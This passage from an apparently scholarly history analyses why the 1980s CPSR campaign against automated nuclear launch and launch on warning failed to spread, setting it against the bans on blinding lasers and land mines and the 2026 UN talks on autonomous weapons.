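where *W* is the warning time before impact, *C* is the time officers need to check the warning and *L* is the time needed to get the missiles away. Take seven minutes of warning of a submarine's missile, the most that the radars of the 1960s could give. In June 1980 the checks took about 3.2 minutes, and American land-based missiles can now leave about two minutes after their crews receive the order. That gives

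7 − 3.2 − 2 = 1.8 minutes.

If checking took the six minutes that officers needed in November 1979, the government would be one minute short, and would have to skip some of the checking or accept that the first warhead would land before its missiles left. A long-range missile detected 25 minutes before impact would leave 17 minutes with six minutes of checking, but officials would also have to find and brief the president and transmit the order in that time. Experts estimate that this leaves less than ten minutes.

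The campaigners wanted a person to have enough time to doubt the computer, look for other evidence and decide whether retaliation still had a purpose. Riding out an attack provides that time. A promise of human control does not guarantee it, because the promise requires only that the decision time, *D*, be greater than zero.

AI could in principle give the president five more minutes to decide by cutting the checking from six minutes to one. But this would help only if officers had good reason to trust the faster answer, and nobody can test the AI in a real nuclear crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* notes that states have not agreed on how to keep a human in the loop in practice or how to enforce it. A minimum decision time would be a stricter rule than any they have accepted.

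### AI and targeting in 2026

Military staffs already use AI to help choose targets in conventional war. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, a system supplied by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, although many officers could work on different targets at once.

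One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders could not yet tell how much the software contributed.

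Weizenbaum feared a commander who would hardly hesitate to push the button when a computer suggested it. Maven is closer to that scenario than to the "killer robots" that critics saw in Strategic Computing, because people still approve the strikes, but they risk approving too many to examine each one properly.

The campaigns have not produced a limit on such systems. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that governments at talks in Geneva in 2026 considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge, but reached no consensus. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reports that separate negotiations on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves were also in trouble by November.

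### What people learned about software

The campaigners had more success in making software a public issue. Parnas's resignation and the MIT debate drew national coverage, and CPSR took a slide show about the risks of computers in war around the country. The coverage does not show what readers came to believe.

The campaigns' effect on Congress is harder to judge. The campaigners may well have influenced its Office of Technology Assessment, which reached a conclusion close to Parnas's in 1988, after three years of public argument. But the office employed its own experts and had warned about society's dependence on computers as early as 1981, so it could have reached the same view without the campaigners.

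Despite this lesson, presidents can still promise a missile shield before anyone has shown how to test it. President Trump announced a new one, Golden Dome, in 2025, and Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that it may fuel an arms race.

The campaigns plausibly influenced engineering. The RISKS forum gave engineers a shared record of failures, and some people who argued about missile defence also worked on safer software. Around 1990 Parnas helped Canada's nuclear regulator examine the shutdown software for the reactors at Darlington, Ontario. The regulator eventually allowed the plant to run, despite the British campaigners' claim that reliable automatic safety systems for reactors were impossible.

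But engineers had other reasons to study software safety. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Such accidents would have drawn attention to the subject even if nobody had proposed a missile shield.

### From missile warnings to privacy

CPSR also applied its argument about false alarms to police computers. When the FBI wanted to expand its national crime database, CPSR's members objected that the system would invade privacy and was unreliable enough to produce false matches. Finn and DuPont write that the FBI dropped the plan because of CPSR's analysis. This effect is plausible but not documented, because they cite CPSR's president, Eric Roberts, who had an interest in claiming credit.

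The reliability argument was easier to make against the FBI's plan than against launch on warning, where critics had to describe a disaster that had not happened. A police database produces errors every week, and people arrested by mistake can complain to a court or a newspaper, so critics of the FBI's plan could point to actual victims.

CPSR's lobbying also helped bring about a requirement that Sematech, a group of semiconductor companies partly funded by the Pentagon, consult environmental organisations and labour unions. This had nothing to do with automated war, but it was a specific demand that officials in Washington could grant.

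By then the organisation was moving away from its original subject. At its 1989 conference, the leaders disagreed over whether to continue the work on risk and reliability, take up several causes or close. Foundation grants had dried up. In 1990 CPSR received $275,000, the largest gift in its history, from the new Electronic Frontier Foundation for work on civil liberties online. The next issue of the newsletter hardly mentioned the old topics. Jeff Johnson, a board member, argued in 1991 that military computers still needed attention. Membership fell to 2,100 that year and 1,800 by 1995.

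Many of the campaigners remained active elsewhere. Marc Rotenberg, who had directed CPSR's Washington office, co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center in 1994. Gary Chapman, CPSR's first executive director and a former Army Special Forces medic, kept writing about war and computers, and warned that "automating our ignorance of how to cope with war" would bring more disaster. Lucy Suchman, who had helped write CPSR's assessment of Strategic Computing, later joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts that campaigns against autonomous weapons.

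## Why the norm did not cascade

In the 1990s, campaigners against blinding lasers and anti-personnel land mines obtained treaties. The computing professionals who campaigned in the 1980s obtained no treaty, and most of their colleagues never adopted their rule. Possible reasons include improving machines, military funding, secrecy, weak backing, the end of the Cold War, armies that already agreed with part of the rule, and a profession that wanted computers to do more. Some of these conditions were also present in campaigns that succeeded, so those conditions cannot explain the failure by themselves.

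### The part that governments already accepted

The campaigners' broadest demand was that no computer should launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. Military officers had their own reason to want this, because they would lose control of missiles that could fire themselves. Borenstein spent a week advising officers on military computers, and wrote in *My life as a NATO collaborator* (1989) that there had been "much well-justified resistance" to letting computers fire missiles alone. Soviet planners had secretly rejected a fully automatic system. Governments therefore gave up little when they began to promise human control in 2022.

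The narrower demands were harder to accept, and their failure is the main thing to explain. CPSR and its allies wanted governments to stop planning to launch on warning, to keep expert systems out of critical military decisions and to abandon the Strategic Defense Initiative. Each would have required a government to give up something it valued. Launch on warning, for example, protected missiles in fixed silos.

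The number of governments involved also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink's rough threshold of a third of states would be 65 of the United Nations' 193 members. In 2025, 118 members voted for human control of nuclear weapons, but none of them had such weapons. In the 1980s only the United States and the Soviet Union had the satellites and radars to launch on warning, so the rule could not work unless both adopted it. A government that hesitated over land mines could watch dozens of similar governments give them up, while each superpower had only its rival to follow.

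### How two other weapons came under a ban

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares how campaigners against blinding lasers, land mines and, later, autonomous weapons described the problem, whom they recruited and where they negotiated.

Armies had been interested in lasers since the mid-1960s, mostly for measuring distances and guiding munitions. Lasers can also destroy optical sensors and eyes. When diplomats first discussed laser weapons in the 1970s, they treated them as a future problem, less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland decided to pursue a ban in 1986, and the Red Cross joined the effort three years later. It held four meetings at which experts explained how the injury damages the eye and affects the rest of a soldier's life. Some officials thought blinding was more humane than killing. Campaigners answered that the damage was sudden, permanent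 and untreatable, and that people dread blindness because they can easily imagine it.

In 1995 states adopted a ban on blinding laser weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The United States had opposed the ban but became one of its main supporters after adopting its own policy against using such lasers. It also secured a narrow text that covers only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep all their other lasers.

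Land mines were a harder case, because armies already owned millions of them and considered them legal, defensive and indispensable. Campaigners collected figures from field hospitals, published photographs of people who had lost limbs, and cited evidence that mines had little effect on who won a war. By the mid-1990s their coalition had more than a thousand member organisations. A conference of the same UN convention produced only weak rules, so in 1996 Canada began separate negotiations. Decisions there could pass by a two-thirds majority, and only states that supported a ban had full voting rights. The treaty was ready to sign fourteen months later, although China, India and Russia had stayed out of the negotiations.

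| Campaign | What states had to give up | Harm that people could see | Main backers | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Very little from lasers, but everyone understood blindness | Red Cross, Human Rights Watch, Sweden, France | Treaty, 1995 |
| Land mines | All anti-personnel mines | Maimed civilians, photographed and counted | The same two organisations, a thousand others, Canada | Treaty, 1997 |
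| Launch on warning and automated battle | Ways of using missiles and computers that they would keep | False alarms, but no launch | Small professional groups | No treaty |
| Autonomous weapons | Attacks without human control | A few reported cases | Red Cross, Human Rights Watch, Austria, Brazil and others | Talks until 2028 |

In both successful campaigns, most governments came to think they could do without the weapon. Few had seen much military use for a laser that only blinded people. The mine campaigners had to use evidence to change officers' minds about how useful mines were. CPSR had no similar evidence that launch on warning was useless. Borning argued that it was dangerous and that a country could avoid needing it, but planners who feared an attack on their silos could accept the danger and still want the option.

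Concluding from a treaty that states cannot have valued the weapon risks circular reasoning. The mine case helps avoid this, because armies called mines indispensable before the campaign began. Their value to governments was therefore not fixed, and a different campaign might have changed what governments thought of launch on warning.

### Arguments that a better machine could answer

The reliability argument's main weakness, that engineers may fix the fault, also affects the campaign against autonomous weapons. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, published a year before their comparison of the three campaigns, Rosert and Sauer pointed out that campaigners mostly argued that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians. If engineers built a machine that could, the argument would no longer hold. It also implied that there was nothing wrong with letting machines kill soldiers, and it gave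 governments grounds to allow such weapons wherever there were few civilians, such as the high seas.

They wanted campaigners to rely instead on human dignity. A machine does not understand what it means to take a life, so in their view it treats anyone it kills, soldier or civilian, as a data point. Although the victim dies either way, they argued that being killed by a machine rather than a human matters to the person dying. They thought it matters even more to the society that does the killing, because a country whose soldiers never have to live with having killed someone may lose its restraint.

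The reply's argument about society is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on what a dying person is owed. But it is a prediction about what happens to countries that use such weapons, and experience could prove it wrong. The reply also cited polls in which 55 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 percent of Germans opposed giving AI control over weapons in war, but these figures don't show whether people were thinking about dignity or about malfunctions.

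Improvements in computing do not explain the campaigners' failure in the 1980s well. DARPA's expert systems disappointed their sponsors, and nobody wrote the software for Reagan's missile shield. The argument that computers were unreliable was as strong in 1989 as it had been in 1983, yet governments kept launch on warning.

The mine campaign is further evidence against it. Its central complaint, that a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, was also about a technical limitation. Engineers had a partial remedy, mines that switch themselves off after a set time, and the UN conference treated these "smart" mines more leniently than "dumb" ones. The campaigners demanded a ban on both kinds and got it. Because they could point to thousands of victims, governments found it difficult to argue that the next model would be better.

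Better technology did not weaken the case against blinding lasers, because an improved laser would only blind people more effectively. The computing professionals' most durable argument was similar. McCracken, Parnas and Thompson held that nobody can test a machine built for nuclear war without having a nuclear war, and this remains true however capable the machine is.

### A week in Berchtesgaden

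Borenstein was a pacifist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University on making computers easier to use. The Defense Department had paid for his graduate programme. In 1987 NATO invited him to a workshop on how people use computers in military command, and he nearly refused because he expected to find many of its ideas dangerous. The officer running his panel told him that this was a reason to come. That September, 51 people met in Berchtesgaden, in the Bavarian Alps.

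The existing systems were very hard to use. A retired British air commodore told Borenstein that an officer who wanted to know how many planes were at a base had to type something like "DD c=b 27 a16". NATO hoped to help staff with "embedded training", in which they would practise on the real command computer while it ran a simulation. Borenstein objected that lives might then depend on whether the word "SIMULATION" appeared at the top of the screen. NORAD had already accidentally sent simulated missiles to its live displays in November 1979.

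He also worried about help systems that used artificial intelligence. An operator with seconds to decide might press the help key, read a recommendation to push the red button, and push it. If people always did what the computer advised, he argued, having a person there would make little difference.

The officers took these dangers seriously. When a civilian dismissed one danger as too unlikely to discuss, the officers sided with Borenstein. The contractors were less interested. One agreed that his system was probably more likely than a conventional one to give catastrophically wrong advice, "if you were interested in that sort of question". The panel's report recommended avoiding embedded training in certain settings. The panel compromised on artificial intelligence, writing that it was not "yet" ready for such systems but that NATO should continue to fund the research. Borenstein thought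 most of the researchers knew this was dishonest, but only the military would pay for their work, so they could not tell it that the result would never be safe enough.

This is Borenstein's memory of one meeting, and he suspected that the officers he met were better than average. Still, it shows in detail how military money could affect expert advice. Borenstein spoke and the officers were willing to listen, but the money made specialists describe their own field less plainly to the people who relied on their advice, so they said "not yet" instead of a firm "no".

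Dependence on military money therefore helps to explain why the rule did not spread among computing professionals, but it explains much less about governments. Parnas had been a Navy consultant for years, which gave his opposition more weight. By 2015, when commercial companies paid for a great deal of AI research, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter warning of a "military AI arms race" (Sauer 2016, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*). More than a decade later, governments had still not agreed to ban autonomous weapons.

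### What doctors could ask of each other

CPSR had copied its methods from the physicians' movement, but few doctors earned their living from nuclear weapons. A doctor who described burns and radiation sickness was asking colleagues to oppose something that other people had built, while CPSR was asking computer professionals to condemn work that many of them did every day.

Physicians also took part in the campaigns that led to treaties. Physicians for Human Rights helped collect the hospital data on land mines, and Physicians for Social Responsibility supported the ban on blinding lasers. In both cases doctors had injuries to describe. An international federation of physicians later launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which Rosert and Sauer describe as reviving the scientific evidence of the weapons' effects on people. In 2017 states adopted a treaty prohibiting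 nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations.

The physicians had much of what CPSR lacked, including a respected profession, an international organisation and support from many governments, yet they could not change the policy of a country that had the weapons. If CPSR had been as large and as free of military ties as the doctors, it might have persuaded more of its own profession, but probably not the Pentagon.

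Doctors could also appeal to a duty their colleagues already accepted. Computing had no equivalent, and some of its leading figures understood responsibility in almost the opposite way. In his 1984 memo, McCarthy complained that most organisations used computers to do their old work more cheaply with less skilled staff, and seldom asked how customers or students might benefit. He wanted a society of professionals to find and promote such benefits, and suggested calling it "Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility", the name the Palo Alto group had registered the year before.

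The first project on his list was to stop people practising medicine or law with fake degrees. Databases would record each graduate's age, sex, eye colour and perhaps fingerprints, which an impostor would have to match. This would protect patients and clients, but CPSR's privacy campaigners would later oppose databases that kept too much personal information, and both sides could sincerely call their position responsible.

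One man's memo cannot show how many of his colleagues agreed with him, but it does show that the campaigners first had to persuade engineers that responsibility could mean not building a computer. Dunant, by contrast, could appeal to a standard nations already held when he asked them to show mercy to the wounded. The need for this persuasion would have slowed the norm's spread within the profession even without military funding, but it had little bearing on governments, which can sign a treaty without programmers' agreement.

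### A policy that nobody could photograph

Campaigners usually need to show that someone has broken the rule. The mine campaigners published lists of states that objected to the ban and praised those that supported it. People could also dig up a mine and find out who had made it. Launch on warning, by contrast, depended on orders and timing. The same missile in the same silo could be launched before or after the first explosion, and only a few officials knew which was planned. Clifford Johnson had to rely on hints in officials' testimony, and nobody in the West could protest against Perimeter while its existence was secret.

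The campaigners' problem with secrecy therefore came from the kind of rule they were proposing. A treaty against launch on warning would have had the same problem, because inspectors who could count missiles still could not check what a president intended to do. Rosert and Sauer find a similar problem with autonomous weapons. Autonomy leaves no characteristic wound, and because it is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, a drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that a pilot controls.

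The laser case suggests that people could have taken automated launch seriously without a disaster happening first. States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, largely because people could already imagine being blind. People in the 1980s could imagine nuclear war too, and millions of them marched against it, but they could not easily picture the computer's part in starting one. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came closest to showing it, but they ended with officers correctly deciding that no attack was under way, so officials could present each one as evidence that the safeguards worked.

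### The organisations that choose the causes

International campaigns form around some causes but not others that seem just as serious. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, noted that campaigners had got several weapons banned since the early 1990s, but that at least as many comparable weapons had escaped attention. She argued that which issues were taken up depended heavily on a few well-connected organisations, chiefly the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch in the case of disarmament. Researchers call such organisations gatekeepers, because other groups and many governments notice an issue only after a gatekeeper has adopted it.

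Autonomous weapons, one of Carpenter's examples, soon became a test of the theory. She contrasted land mines and blinding lasers with two neglected subjects, depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, according to *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*, a Duck of Minerva blog post containing her abstract. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Lucy Suchman of CPSR later joined, had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2009, but for the first few years it reached mainly academics and other experts. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots coalition began work in 2013, and by 2014 governments were discussing the weapons in Geneva.

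The experts and their arguments had hardly changed in that time, so the gatekeepers' new backing probably made much of the difference. But American drone strikes were also in the news, and AI was improving quickly. Gatekeepers may also prefer causes they expect to win, in which case their support is partly a sign of good prospects.

CPSR never had a backer of this kind. The ACM would not take a position, IFIP's leaders sent back a statement as too political, and no government proposed a rule against launch on warning as Sweden had against blinding lasers. The later campaign's progress suggests that a gatekeeper might have put automated launch on an international agenda in the 1980s.

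### Fourteen years of talks about killer robots

By 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and 30 states supported its call for a ban. Support then grew quickly. In November 2026 the campaign's own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, included half the members of the United Nations, although a state can support a binding agreement without wanting a complete ban.

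Computing professionals remained active, and in 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against their company's work on Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting project. Google let its contract lapse. This was a clearer success than CPSR ever had with a weapons system, because the employees could withhold work that their company needed. But the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including Palantir.

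Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The Red Cross statement *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), issued during the conference, urged states to act at once to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The UN secretary-general and Pope Leo XIV also wanted binding rules.

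Because the convention works by consensus, any member could prevent an agreement. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued the talks informally. The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, on which a group of experts will report in 2028. The text does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding.

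The UN's head of disarmament called this a significant achievement, but admitted that others might see it less positively. Max Tegmark, a physicist and campaigner at MIT, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Supporters of a ban could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the campaigns against land mines and cluster bombs each left after a single failed conference, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for about ten years. A separate treaty might shame countries that don't join, as the mine treaty did, but it would probably begin without the United States and Russia. Both expect autonomous weapons to be useful, mainly because a machine can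 react faster than any human operator.

Because autonomous weapons are hard to define, Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners ask states for a positive duty to keep people in control instead of a ban on a category of machine. Nuclear-armed states have made a similar promise about their nuclear weapons, and it has the same weakness, since someone has to decide how much control is enough.

### CPSR after the Cold War

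CPSR shrank from a peak of 3,100 members in 21 chapters to 1,800 members by 1995, as its original subject came to seem less urgent. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate of how near the world is to catastrophe, from six to ten minutes before midnight in April 1990, and to seventeen minutes in 1991.

Funding changed CPSR's direction. In 1989 the organisation could barely pay its staff, and when Gary Chapman left as executive director it could not afford to replace him immediately. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's gift of $275,000 for civil liberties work probably saved it. Finn and DuPont trace CPSR's interest in civil liberties to the mid-1980s, when Chapman and Severo Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and happened to receive good articles on the subject.

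Several founders thought the change was a mistake. Before a leadership meeting in February 1991, Terry Winograd, a former president, wrote to the others that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work and that his professional knowledge had little to do with it. He suggested splitting CPSR in two. Ornstein could not see how CPSR's expertise qualified it to comment on most of these problems. William Harrison had made much the same objection to anti-war resolutions in 1969, but now it came from someone who had helped found CPSR to oppose nuclear war. Suchman wrote that colleagues used the words "drift" and "development" for the same process.

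The foundation's money had run out by 1994, and CPSR survived as a shrinking "big tent" for many causes until it dissolved in 2013. The closure announcement, published by the Public Sphere Project, also blamed a general decline in membership organisations and noted that hundreds or thousands of other groups now worked on computing and society.

Finn and DuPont argue that CPSR's understanding of technology changed over these years. At first the organisation was "substantivist", meaning that it saw technologies as carrying their own values and shaping society to match. Computers for nuclear war seemed to push the world towards war whatever their users intended, so the responsible course was to limit them. Later CPSR became "instrumentalist", treating computers as tools that people could design for good purposes, and campaigned for better networks and privacy software. Finn and DuPont think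 this outlook left it poorly equipped to challenge the computer industry, because a company could always claim a good purpose.

CPSR's newsletters and letters support much of this account, but the early organisation was probably less substantivist than the account suggests. In public, CPSR usually objected that a system did not work, and someone who thinks computers are neutral tools can make the same objection. Its private discussions of whether military computing was wrong were closer to substantivism. If this reading is right, CPSR did not have to abandon a philosophy in 1990, because its public arguments had never committed it to one. This made it easier for members to move from unreliable missile warnings to unreliable police databases, and then to subjects where reliability hardly mattered.

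Finn and DuPont also find that CPSR achieved more policy changes after it opened a Washington office and began to lobby. This suggests that its early decision to educate the public and avoid lobbying limited its influence on policy. But the change also left many members feeling that they were no longer working out together how to be responsible professionals.

The end of the Cold War removed the fear that had led people to join CPSR, which explains why the campaign faded but not why it had failed to change policy during eight years of growth. Yet the land mine campaign flourished in the same years, partly because governments had begun to think more about the safety of individuals and less about the defence of borders. Mines also went on injuring people after the wars had ended.

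### More explanations than cases

Comparing four campaigns cannot isolate a cause. If each of the seven explanations is either true or false of a campaign, there are 128 possible combinations, and the campaigns are examples of only four. The campaigns also differ in ways that none of the explanations covers, such as how many governments had to agree. Two of the four attract attention because they succeeded, and researchers who start from successes tend to find conditions that many forgotten failures also shared.

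The best evidence comes from documents within the campaigns that record why people acted as they did. For governments, these documents favour the explanation that launch on warning was useful. Officials wanted it to deter an attack on the silos and keep Moscow uncertain. None of them defended it by saying that computers had become reliable, and they did not need to answer the reliability argument.

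This resistance was harder to overcome because secrecy kept campaigners from proving a violation, and because so few governments were involved that campaigners could not put pressure on the two superpowers by first persuading other states to change their policies. The lack of a powerful backer probably kept the issue off the international agenda. The campaign against autonomous weapons has had such backers since 2012, but the countries that most want the weapons have still prevented a treaty, so a powerful backer would probably not have been enough for CPSR.

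The records suggest other causes within the profession. In 1958 Saul Gorn expected government work to divide the ACM, and in 1987 such work still affected what Borenstein's colleagues were willing to write. Disagreements over what responsibility required are also well documented, but they are hard to separate from financial interest. An engineer on a defence contract had a financial reason to prefer McCarthy's view, and could also have believed it.

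It may also be too soon to say the norm has failed. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach twenty states, and by 2026 only 68 years had passed since Berkeley's committee named automated launch as an undesirable use of computers. In 1911, 63 years after Seneca Falls, an observer could have written a similar list of reasons why women's suffrage had not spread.
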